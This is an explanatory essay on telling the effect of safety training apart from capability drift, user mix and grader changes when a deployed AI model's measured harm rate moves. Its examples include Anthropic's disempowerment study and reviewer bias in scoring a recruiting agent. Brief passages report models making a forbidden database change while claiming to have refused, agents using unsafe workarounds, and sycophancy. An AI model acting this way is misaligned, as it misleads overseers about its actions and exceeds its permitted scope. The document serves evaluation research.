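# Telling the effect of safety training from changes in capability when a deployed AI model's measured harm rate changes

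## Why one measured harm rate cannot show what caused its change

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue or answer what a user types. A model is *deployed* when a company puts it into a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent (a model allowed to run commands and edit files). Companies often replace deployed models, and they tend to change many things at once between versions, including the training data, the size of the network, and the amount of computation the model uses for each answer. They also add *safety training*, which is further training meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests and cause less harm unprompted.

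To find out whether safety training worked, a company can sample conversations and have a *grader* label each one harmful or harmless under a written definition. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that only sorts items into categories) or another language model. The *harm rate* is the share of conversations that really are harmful. The company measures the share that the grader flagged, which is only a *proxy* for the harm rate because graders miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones.

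Measured harm rates can rise or fall between releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested eight model releases in two phases, reports that the success rate of harmful prompts rose by 8% for the GPT family and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Safety training may have become worse in the first two families and better in the other two. But the models also became more capable between releases, and greater capability can change a harm rate by itself.

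### Capability and propensity

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model as having the *capability* to do something if it would usually succeed when it tried. The model's *propensities* are the things it is inclined to do. For example, a model may know how to help somebody build a weapon and still refrain. Safety training mostly changes a model's propensities.

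For requests whose purpose is harmful, the two combine roughly as a product:

$$\text{share ending in harm} = \text{share the model goes along with} \times \text{share of those in which it succeeds}$$

Safety training should reduce the share of harmful requests a model complies with, while greater capability raises the share of those it completes successfully. A less capable model that complies with every harmful request may therefore do less harm than a more capable one that refuses half of them.

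Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, ran something close to a pure test of the success factor. They gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm and 36 tasks that could each end in an unsafe state. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did the tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model computes before it acts. Its safety training was the same at every setting, and it never refused a task. The share of unsafe outcomes still rose from 72% at low effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high, an overall increase of nearly a third, because the share of failed attempts fell from about 28% to about 6%. The samples are small, since the percentages work out to 26 of 36 tasks at low effort and 33 of 35 at high.

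Harm that nobody asked for can also rise with capability. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary error, with no attacker involved, blocks their task. More capable models are better at finding workarounds, some of which are unsafe. Among OpenAI's models, the newer and more capable ones appeared more likely to use unsafe workarounds, but the paper notes that it had few runs from models outside the GPT-5 series, so this evidence is only suggestive.

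Plain carelessness ought to go the other way, and there is some evidence that it does. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine models carry out 20 business-software tasks repeatedly, and detected damage by comparing the database before and after each run. A small model of 8 billion parameters caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and the most capable model on 1. Khurdi calls this an observed gradient and declines to call it causal, because the more capable models also came from different families with different training. (So the trouble with reading a change over time turns up again in a comparison between models.)

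Medical advice is a similar case. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored models on real consultation cases and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A more thorough model should omit less. But Wu and colleagues warn that as systems improve, doctors come to trust them and find the remaining errors harder to notice, which makes those errors more likely to reach a patient. Harm per error could therefore rise even as the number of errors per answer falls.

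Greater capability can raise accidental harm as well as deliberate harm. In one group of Sun and Zhang's tasks, the instructions were innocent but dangerous in the particular scene, and unsafe outcomes rose from 71% at low effort to 94% at high effort. The harm came from completing the task, which a competent agent did. In other settings, capability hardly affects harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores answers about human-rights situations, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points of capability but worsened the average harm score by only 0.09. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, likewise describes general capability as largely decoupled from safety propensity.

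So whether greater capability raises or lowers the harm rate depends on the harm, and an analyst cannot work it out from general principles. Most existing tests of propensity don't solve this problem either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests often conflate propensity with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. It also reports that the two together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

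### Four terms and one equation

Let $P_0$ be the proxy before an update and $P_1$ the proxy after it. Logarithms are convenient here because causes that multiply a rate become terms that add: halving a rate always contributes −0.69, whether the rate was 40 or 4,000. The change is then

$$\ln P_1 - \ln P_0 = \Delta_{\text{intervention}} + \Delta_{\text{capability}} + \Delta_{\text{traffic}} + \Delta_{\text{grader}}$$

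The terms correspond to four steps that turn the old deployment into the new one: changing the safety training, then everything else about the model's abilities, then the users and their conversations, then the grader. Each term is the change in the log of the proxy at its step. These changes add up to the total change by construction, so the equation assumes nothing about how the causes interact, although the size of each term can depend on the order of the steps.

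The company wants to know $\Delta_{\text{intervention}}$, which covers everything the safety training did, including any side effect on the model's abilities. $\Delta_{\text{capability}}$ covers *capability drift*, the change in what the model can do that did not come from the safety training.

$\Delta_{\text{traffic}}$ comes from changes in the *traffic mix*, meaning who uses the model and what they talk about. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a sensitive topic, and the grader flags 3,000 per 100,000 of those and 10 per 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is about 40 per 100,000. If some users leave and the sensitive share falls from 1% to two-thirds of 1%, the overall rate falls by a quarter, to about 30 per 100,000, even though the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

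$\Delta_{\text{grader}}$ comes from any change in how the grader labels, and it can be large enough to reverse the direction of a result. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search for harmful prompts to probe four generations of Google's Gemma models. One way of scoring counts an attack as a success only if the model both fails to refuse and says something harmful. On that criterion the success rate rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3. The first version of Mitra's paper had counted every non-refusal, which gives 45.5% and 68.7%. Both criteria show a clear rise. But imagine a company that used the loose criterion for the old model and the strict one for the new. It would have reported a drop from 45.5% to 33.7%, about a quarter, while the model was in fact getting worse on either measure. (Analysts can correct for a grader's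 errors, if they have measured the error rates of both graders.)

Statisticians call an effect *identified* when the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. One before-and-after comparison gives only the number on the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side has four unknowns, so the intervention effect is not identified.

Sampling more conversations makes the measured harm rate more precise, but it doesn't show how much of a change in that rate came from safety training and how much came from changes in capability. At 40 flags per 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million yields about 400 flags, and the random error on the rate is around 5%. With a hundred million conversations, the error falls to around 0.5%.

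### From 40 to 30

Suppose the proxy falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000 after an update that included new safety training. To be generous, suppose also that the traffic mix and the grader stayed exactly the same, so that both of their terms are zero. Two unknowns remain. All of the following accounts fit the data perfectly:

| What happened | Training multiplied the rate by | Capability multiplied it by | Sum of logarithms | New rate |
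|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training did all the work | 0.75 | 1 | −0.288 + 0 | 30 |
| Capability raised harm by half, and training halved it | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.693 + 0.405 | 30 |
| Capability cut harm by a quarter, and training did nothing | 1 | 0.75 | 0 − 0.288 | 30 |

Infinitely many other combinations of effects fit the same measured change. For any positive capability multiplier $c$, a training multiplier of $0.75/c$ gives a combined multiplier of $0.75$. For instance, if capability had halved the harm rate, then safety training must have raised it by 50%.

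What the company should do depends on which explanation is correct. If training halved the harm rate while capability changes were pushing it up, the company should keep training and should expect the rate to rise if it stops. If training had no effect, the company is spending money on it for nothing, and its good result depends on further capability changes also happening to lower the rate.

An assumption about the sign of the capability term would put a bound on the effect of training. If capability drift can only have raised this kind of harm, then training cut the rate by at least a quarter. If drift can only have lowered it, then training cut the rate by at most a quarter and may even have raised it. Because the evidence about capability is mixed, the sign is in doubt and neither bound is available. For a narrow category of harm, such as help with a difficult technical crime, an analyst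 might defend the assumption that greater capability increases harm. For a broad category that combines misuse with accidents, either sign would be hard to defend.

Real comparisons have the same problem. Mitra kept the judge and the search procedure the same across generations, so a change of grader does not explain the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but several other explanations remain. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, which may have disturbed the earlier safety training. Google may have changed its safety-training recipe or used an unusual mix of data. Or the model may have become more capable, which gives the automated search more to find. Mitra says that the data do not rule these out and that doing so would take access to training details. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), a study of gender discrimination across generations of OpenAI's models, likewise claims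 only an observed pattern, not a causal effect of any single training step. One reason it gives is that "capability gains alone change what a model says about any topic."

### The rate that would have occurred without the training

The before-and-after difference answers a question that nobody was really asking. The useful question compares two versions of the same moment: the deployment as it is, and the deployment as it would have been at the same date, with the same users, the same grader and the same general progress in the model, if the company had left the safety training out. In symbols,

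$$\Delta_{\text{intervention}} = \ln P_1(\text{with training}) - \ln P_1(\text{without training})$$

The quantity on the far right is the *counterfactual*. (Under this definition, the training is switched on last, after all other changes.) The company observes a rate of 30 for the deployment with training, but it can't observe a rate for the same deployment without training, because that deployment never existed. Using the old rate of 40 instead assumes that nothing else changed.

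Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, criticise this substitution in studies of deployed machine learning. They give the example of an organisation whose results were already improving before it installed a new system. Average results are better after the launch than before, so the simple comparison favours the system. But results would have been better still if the earlier trend had continued, so the system did harm relative to that trend.

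An earlier reading lets the company estimate the training's effect. The proxy was about 27 one interval before it was 40, so it had grown by half before the safety training. If it had grown by half again, the next reading would have been 60. The actual reading was 30, so the training halved the rate. In the equation, the company estimates the sum of the three unwanted terms at +0.405 and subtracts it from −0.288, which leaves −0.693. It does not need to know how much of the growth came from capability and how much from traffic.

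This looks like a solution, and it is one if the old trend would have continued. How much hangs on that? Quite a lot:

- If the rate would have kept growing by half per interval, the counterfactual is 60 and training cut the rate by 50%.
- If it would have kept adding the same *amount*, about 13 per interval, the counterfactual is about 53 and training cut the rate by about 44%.
- If growth had already stopped, the counterfactual is 40 and training cut the rate by 25%.
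- If 40 was a passing spike and the rate was about to return to 27, then training made the rate about a tenth *higher* than it would have been.

A single earlier reading cannot help choose among these explanations. Together with the current reading, it shows whether the harm rate rose or fell, but every explanation consistent with both readings fits them equally well.

The standard statistical method for this problem makes the difficulty explicit. In an *interrupted time series*, analysts fit a trend to readings from before an intervention, extend it past the intervention, and measure how far the later readings depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the usual model. With the log of the proxy as the outcome, it reads

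$$\ln P_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t$$

Here $T$ counts time, $X_t$ is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it, $\beta_1$ is the old trend, $\beta_2$ is a sudden change of level and $\beta_3$ is a change of slope. Three readings cannot determine four coefficients. Without the change of slope, the readings 27, 40 and 30 determine the other three exactly: the trend raises the rate by about half between readings, and the change of level roughly halves it. This perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because no reading is left to test it.

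Extending the earlier trend accounts only for drift that continues at the same pace. If the new version also brought a jump in capability, or if the company replaced the grader in the same week, any resulting change in the harm rate will be wrongly credited to the safety training. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of waiting times for cancer treatment in Kenya, states that the analysis is valid only if the intervention is the only thing that changed at that moment. New model versions almost never meet this condition because they change many things at once.

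### What further information can help

A longer baseline lets an analyst check whether the earlier trend was real. Researchers disagree about how many readings are enough. The Kenyan study cites one recommendation of at least three on each side of the intervention and another of at least fifty in all. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese study, asks for eight on each side and notes that shorter series need stronger assumptions about the counterfactual. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no fixed number, and add that old readings can mislead if the trend has since changed. They had 59 monthly readings for their example, the effect of Italy's 2005 smoking ban on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, but were still concerned that hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for the same condition, in effect a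 change of grader. A company that ships a new model every few months may never collect a long series under stable conditions.

Some researchers use the change between two readings taken before an intervention in place of a control group. *Writing group program reduces academic procrastination* did this with 20 graduate students, testing them twice before a course and once directly after it. This method works best when the results stay the same between the two early tests. In the company's case, the rate rose by half between them, which shows that it was drifting but not how it would have changed afterward.

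A **comparison group** is a deployment observed over the same weeks that did not receive the new safety training. Say a second product received the same capability upgrade and the same grader, but not the training, and its proxy rose from 20 to 30. Applying that 50% growth to the first product again gives a counterfactual of 60, this time without extrapolating from the past. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* counts before-and-after comparisons with a comparable control group among the strong designs short of a randomised experiment, following a classification that Campbell and Stanley published in 1963. The estimate now depends on a different assumption, that the two products' proxies would have changed in proportion without the training. That is a strong assumption if one product serves programmers and the other serves teenagers.

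With **fixed inputs**, the old and new versions answer the same stored prompts and the same grader labels both sets of answers, so the traffic and grader terms drop to zero. This leaves the *version effect*, the whole difference in behaviour between two versions on the same inputs. Mitra reports a comparison of this kind, with 400 standard prompts and no automated search, in which 5.2% of attacks succeeded on Gemma 2 and 11.3% on Gemma 3. The comparison shows that the model changed, but not how much of the change came from safety training and how much from capability.

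A second proxy is useful if it responds differently to the possible causes. An analyst could track a kind of error that safety training should not affect but that capability drift or a new user population should. If that rate also moved, one of those becomes a more likely explanation. The second proxy could also measure the same harm in another way. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models carried out a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader reading the transcript would mark those runs as safe refusals, and only a comparison of the databases revealed the damage. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* describes a related risk, in which safety training suppresses explicit markers such as slurs and threats, so the safety score improves while discrimination persists in forms the score does not count. Agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence if both miss the same harms.

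The most direct remedy is to train a version of the new model without the safety training, to show what the harm rate would have been without it. The developer takes the same starting model, applies the rest of the update, and tests the result and the real new version on the same inputs with the same grader. Both models share the same capability changes, so those changes cancel when the developer compares their harm rates. Outsiders can hardly ever do this because they have neither the starting model nor the training recipe, and the developer may have to pay for a second model that it never intends to release. The result also holds only for the tested inputs. If those differ from what real users send, the developer still needs an argument for why the deployed harm rate should have changed by the same factor.

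## Anthropic's disempowerment study: a rising rate with no identified cause

The evidence outsiders usually get is a trend that a developer has measured in its own user data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed example in January 2026. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tracked one kind of harm through fourteen months of user feedback and found that its rate rose. They had half a million conversations and used the same grader throughout, but declined to name a cause.

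### What the study measured

Sharma and colleagues define the harm, *disempowerment*, as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a chat transcript what somebody truly values, so the study measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, a conversation has *reality distortion potential* if the assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them. It has *value judgment distortion potential* if the user keeps asking the assistant to rule on who is a good person, and *action distortion potential* if the user has the assistant write their messages to a partner and sends them word for word.

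The measured rate is a proxy for harm, because a language model assigns the labels and each label describes a risk of harm, not whether harm occurred.

The main sample contains 1,499,397 consumer conversations from the Claude.ai website, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as pure coding work. It also discarded those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study does not cover misuse. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe" on each form of disempowerment potential, and on four "amplifying factors" such as the user's vulnerability.

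Severe cases were rare. Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), for value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe", so the severe rates are better read as orders of magnitude than as precise figures.

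### The rise in the feedback data

One week in December cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, but it keeps feedback for longer. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 and graded them all with the same prompts. The sample includes about 42,857 conversations for each full month and 6,475 for November 2025, which was incomplete.

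The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The shares stayed below 10% throughout, but the section on historical trends includes no single figure for the rise. By November 2025, *mild* reality distortion potential had reached about 5% of rated conversations, and moderate user vulnerability about 4%. The share of conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, rose from June to about 1% in August, then fell partway back.

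Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just before the rate rose most steeply. Sharma and colleagues note the timing but say they can't attribute the increase to any specific model version because their data are observational.

The December sample cannot be used as the next data point in this series. It covers ordinary traffic, while the feedback comes from users who chose to rate an answer, often because it was notably good or bad. A lower rate in the December sample than in the feedback would therefore not be evidence that Claude had improved.

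Using one grader for all fourteen months removes most of the grader term from the equation for a changing rate. Opus 4.5 might still judge one model's writing style more harshly than another's, and a check on 50 conversations is far too small to show whether it does.

### Model behaviour

The timing is the best evidence that the new models caused the rise. However, the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, which is evidence against them being the only cause. Slow adoption could also explain the gradual climb. Monthly usage figures for each model would help test this, but Sharma and colleagues give them only for December 2025, by which time Sonnet 4's share had fallen to 0.56% of conversations.

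The measured rate rose even though Anthropic reports that *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth, has declined across model generations. Sycophantic agreement is the most common route to reality distortion in the study. Both findings may be correct, because training may have made Claude less likely to agree with a given delusion while more users arrived with delusions. The reported decline is the closest Anthropic's account comes to measuring similar behaviour across training changes, but the account gives no figures for it, so readers cannot compare it with the rise.

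Training could also have made the models more disempowering. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, so a developer that trained on approval might reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with a *preference model*, a model that predicts which answers people prefer and that developers use to score answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. These were about as disempowering as answers chosen without it. This result gives little support to the idea that preference training drove the rise, although the test used one recent preference model and a grader that the researchers describe as noisy.

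A direct test would hold the conversations fixed and change only the model, as OpenAI later did by replaying stored conversations. Anthropic could also assign users at random to the old or the new model for a few weeks. Comparing people who used each model in the same month would give weaker evidence, because people choose a model partly based on the task.

### Who gives feedback

A more capable model can raise the measured rate even if the number of conversations with disempowerment potential stays the same. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them show disempowerment potential. A new model then writes better code, and 20,000 complaints about broken programs disappear. If there are still 1,000 conversations with disempowerment potential, they now make up 1.25% of the 80,000 rated conversations, up from 1%.

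Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, but their sampling method removes the evidence needed to test it because they drew roughly the same number of conversations from every full month. In the example, they would find about 429 flagged conversations before the new model and 536 after it, which looks just like a real increase. Comparing the total number of ratings in each month would distinguish this possibility from a real increase.

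One narrow version of the selection story can be bounded with the published figures. The thumbs-up share of the feedback rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and approved conversations are more likely to be disempowering ones. Let $p$ be the thumbs-up share, and let $u$ and $d$ be the flagged rates among thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations. The overall rate is

$$r = pu + (1-p)d$$

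If $u$ and $d$ stayed constant, the growth in $p$ would raise $r$ by at most about 11% (a factor of 83.7/75.7, when $d$ is zero). From May to October 2025, when the curve was steepest, the maximum is less than 3%. So a shift from complaints to praise explains little of the June increase by itself. A change in which satisfied users click the button could still explain a lot, because it would also change $u$.

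Grading a random sample of all conversations every month would avoid the problem. The December sample could be the first in this series.

### What users ask, and how far they trust the answer

Software development's share of the feedback shrank, and all six of the riskiest topics grew. This shift alone would raise the overall rate. But the rate also rose *within* the risky topics, so the shift cannot be the whole explanation.

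That check would miss changes within a topic category. Within "personal relationships", for example, users could move from asking for wedding speeches to asking about an abusive partner. Their conversations could also get longer. Under the study's grading rules, a pattern of mild distortions across several messages counts as moderate, so longer conversations could raise the rate even if each answer were as good as before. Grading conversation excerpts of equal length would test for this.

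In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compare each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly disempowerment rate. The correlation is 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Any two quantities that drift steadily for fourteen months will correlate strongly, whether or not they are related. They treat the result only as consistent with users preferring disempowering conversations.

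Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor. A chatbot release does not make its users bereaved or seriously ill, so this is some evidence that something changed among the users. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives suddenly got harder, since they see no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow such a clear trend. More vulnerable people may have begun giving feedback, or the same people may have grown comfortable enough with Claude to tell it more. The model may also have contributed, if a warmer style led users to confide more.

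To test the trust explanation, Anthropic could compare people in their first month of use in late 2024 with people in their first month a year later. Neither group has had time to get used to Claude. If newcomers show the same rise as everybody else, growing familiarity with Claude cannot be the main cause. (Some newcomers will have learned to confide in another company's chatbot, which weakens the test a little.)

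Overall, the evidence counts against the May release being the only cause, but it is quite possible that the release was one of several. Sharma and colleagues also think several mechanisms probably contributed.

### Projecting the earlier trend

Could a statistical analysis of the monthly series do better? An interrupted time series, the method that extends an earlier trend past an intervention, is the obvious candidate. Here is how it would run on the study's calendar, with invented rates:

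1. The analyst takes the date of the break from the release calendar, here the end of May 2025. Looking at the curve first and putting the break where it bends would be a mistake, since most noisy curves bend somewhere.
2. She fits a straight line to the logarithm of the eight monthly rates from October 2024 to May 2025. Suppose the fitted rate starts at 1.00% and grows by 5% a month, which brings it to 1.41% in May.
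3. She extends the line. Another five months of the same growth gives a forecast of 1.80% for October 2025.
4. She compares the forecast with the actual October rate. If that is 2.50%, it lies 39% above the forecast.

The gap means little until she knows how wrong the forecast could be. If the monthly log rates scatter around the line with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of a forecast for month $t^*$ is

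$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t^* - \bar t)^2}{\sum (t - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier months and $\bar t$ is their midpoint. With eight months before the release and a forecast for the thirteenth, the square root comes to 1.69. Say the months scatter by about 10%, so that $s$ is 0.10. Eight points are few from which to estimate a scatter, so a 95% range needs 2.45 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96. The forecast for October then runs from 1.2% to 2.7%, and the actual rate of 2.50% lies inside it.

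Averaging the five full months after the release has limited benefit because all five forecasts depend on the same estimated slope, so an error in the slope shifts them all in the same direction. The average gap would still have to exceed about a third.

Quarterly averages would be nearly useless. Only two full quarters come before the release, and a trend line would fit two points exactly, leaving no scatter from which to estimate the forecast's error. Even with a third quarter, the 95% range for the next quarter's rate would run from about 25% of the forecast to nearly four times the forecast.

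A series of this length can show that a rate rose and could reveal a jump as large as a doubling, but it could easily miss a safety improvement of 10% or 20%. Anthropic also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before the series ended, so comparing the months before and after May would not isolate the effect of a single change.

More data would fix the forecast but not the worse problem of separating the effect of safety training from that of new capabilities. Even if a longer baseline confirmed that the forecast of 1.80% was exactly right, the analyst would know only that the release as a whole multiplied the rate by 1.39. The new safety training and the new capabilities arrived in the same model on the same day, so their before-and-after variables in the regression would have identical values in every month. The analyst could not divide the 1.39 between them, just as the company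 could not divide its fall from 40 to 30. The release may also have changed who gives feedback, which would add a third identical variable.

A developer could separate the effects of the two changes by releasing them at different times. If the capability upgrade came out in March and the safety training in June, the series would contain two breaks, and the analyst could estimate each one.

### When the response follows within days

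An *event study* applies the same idea to a list of dated events, usually by comparing a short window before each event with a short window after it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for autonomous vehicles in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies largely on press reports. They chose 17 events, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions, and compared the average level of reported incidents in the six months before each event with the level in the six months after it.

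After Abraham and colleagues corrected for making 17 comparisons, no event had a statistically significant effect. The changes also did not consistently go in the direction they expected. They expected nine events to raise the level of incidents, but it rose after three of them and fell after four. They expected the other eight to lower it, but it fell after three and rose after four.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its testing within nine days. The analysis uses whole months, so the crash and the suspension have the same before and after periods and get the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. Read as a causal effect, this estimate would mean that the fatal crash made autonomous vehicles safer. Daily data would not have separated the two events either, because the database holds about 0.6 vehicle incidents per month,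 or about 0.2 expected in those nine days.

Abraham and colleagues interpret the lack of significant effects as a sign of a "rapid response cycle", in which companies react so fast that each window captures both the shock and the reaction. This is plausible for Uber, but it is too strong a conclusion for all 17 events, because sparse data would produce the same result. An average six-month window contains between three and four incidents, so even a true doubling to seven would be hard to distinguish from chance.

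New guidance from the US road-safety regulator in September 2017 also appears to have raised incidents by 1.97 standard deviations, but the six months after the guidance overlap almost entirely with the six months before the Uber crash. If incidents were unusually high that winter for some other reason, the guidance could appear to have raised them and the crash to have reduced them.

Abraham and colleagues ran a similar analysis on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and did find a significant drop after an August 2020 TikTok policy. They credit the policy, but when they searched the same data for turning points, they dated the start of the low period to July, a month before the policy.

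The source of the data can even reverse a result. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, and incidents in the press-based database went *up* by 0.37 standard deviations because of the media coverage. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, and in those records Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press database has the same weakness as thumbs-up data, in that a case enters only if somebody finds it worth reporting. (The collision records don't show that Cruise's cars became safer, either. The cars were off the road.)

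AI developers can react even faster than Uber did, since they can change a deployed model within days of a bad week. A monthly harm rate would then combine data from before and after the fix. The rate might also have fallen without any fix, because unusually bad weeks tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The same problem arises with OpenAI's October 2025 update. If the developer gives the fix to a random half of its users first, both versions run during the same days, and the developer can compare them without forecasting what the rate would have been without the fix.

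## A deployed agent scored by reviewers: three updates and background drift

Companies usually send an update to every user at once, so no randomly chosen group stays on the old version for comparison. The analyst then has to compare the jump at the update with the jumps that happen without one. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) estimated both kinds of jump for one deployed agent. The firm also changed its reviewers partway through, which almost hid the agent's improvement.

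### The agent, the scores and the updates

Zara is a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI-training and other remote work. It held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study. Between 26 March and 24 August 2026, three human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. Their checklist had nine groups of items, including latency, interruptions, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito average the nine group scores into an index and report it in standard deviations, so one unit is roughly the typical spread between individual interviews. Reviewers also flagged *critical failures*, such as lost data or audio badly out of sync with the video.

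These scores all measure reliability, and none of the updates was safety training. But the estimation problem is the same as for a harm rate, because the agent, its users and its graders may all have contributed to the change in score.

The firm's code repository gave Zhang and Esposito the dates of three updates:

- On 12 April the firm switched to a new voice model, rewrote the component that selects the agent's speech system, and rewrote much of the prompt.
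- On 16 July it moved to the next voice model, changed how it routes calls by region, and trimmed the prompt.
- On 29 July it added a time limit for reconnecting and a tool that tracks which questions the agent has asked.

The working paper is preliminary, and one of its two authors, Mark Esposito, is micro1's chief economist, according to his faculty profile at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (*Professor Mark Esposito*).

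### Separating the reviewers from the agent

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, define a *severe* reviewer as one who consistently gives lower scores than others, whatever the quality of the work. If reviewer $r$ scores recording $i$ in batch $t$, Zhang and Esposito write the score as

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

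where $\theta_t$ is the agent's quality in that batch, $\gamma_r$ is the reviewer's effect (negative for a severe one), and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is everything peculiar to the recording.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose a lenient reviewer gives the agent an average of 80 out of 100, a strict reviewer gives the same agent 70, and each scores half of the recordings. Then an update ships that has no effect, and the strict reviewer leaves in the same week.

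| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer's average | 80 | 80 |
| Strict reviewer's average | 70 | (has left) |
| Raw average | 75 | 80 |

The raw average rises by 5 points. In the equation, the strict reviewer's share of the scoring fell by 0.5 and their effect relative to the lenient reviewer is −10, so the change in share contributes (−0.5) × (−10) = +5. The lenient reviewer gave a score of 80 in both periods, which shows that the agent did not change.

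Now suppose the strict reviewer had scored everything before the update and the lenient one everything after it. The average would rise from 70 to 80, and no statistical method could separate an improvement in the agent from the change of reviewer. This is why Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish insist on overlap between reviewers. If a firm forgot to arrange overlap but kept the recordings, it can still create some by asking the lenient reviewer to score some of the old ones.

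At micro1, reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Zhang and Esposito's first-stage regression has one indicator for each batch and one for each reviewer except A, so each batch coefficient estimates the average score A would have given that batch.

B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. The gap was 1.40 on latency, where reviewers have to judge how long a pause is too long, and close to zero on frozen video, which is either present or not. The batch alone explains 1.4% of the variation in scores between recordings, and the batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

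The strict reviewer joined here instead of leaving, so the bias ran in the opposite direction from the example. From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's quality on A's scale rose by 0.48, but B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded). Over the whole period the raw trend was nearly flat, while A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose by 0.124 a month.

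The correction assumes that reviewers' severity stays constant. Zhang and Esposito could check this only in part. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, varying more than chance would produce but showing no trend. They could not check whether A and B both became equally more lenient over the summer, which would leave the gap unchanged and look exactly like an improvement in the agent.

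### Background drift

The batch estimates still contain sampling error, so some of their movement is noise. The second stage treats the agent's true quality as a level that moves a little at random between batches:

$$b_t = m_t + e_t, \qquad m_{t+1} - m_t = d_t, \qquad \text{Var}(d_t) = q\,\Delta_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the batch estimate from the first stage, $m_t$ is the true level, $e_t$ is sampling error of known size, $d_t$ is the random movement before the next batch, and $\Delta_t$ is the number of weeks until that batch. The drift rate $q$ is the variance of one week's random movement. Unlike an interrupted time series, this model has no trend, and its forecast becomes less certain with time.

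Zhang and Esposito fit several versions of the model. In one, all movement counts as drift. In another, the level may jump freely across the three intervals that contain an update, so those intervals no longer influence $q$. If the updates had caused most of the movement, the estimated drift should be much lower in this version.

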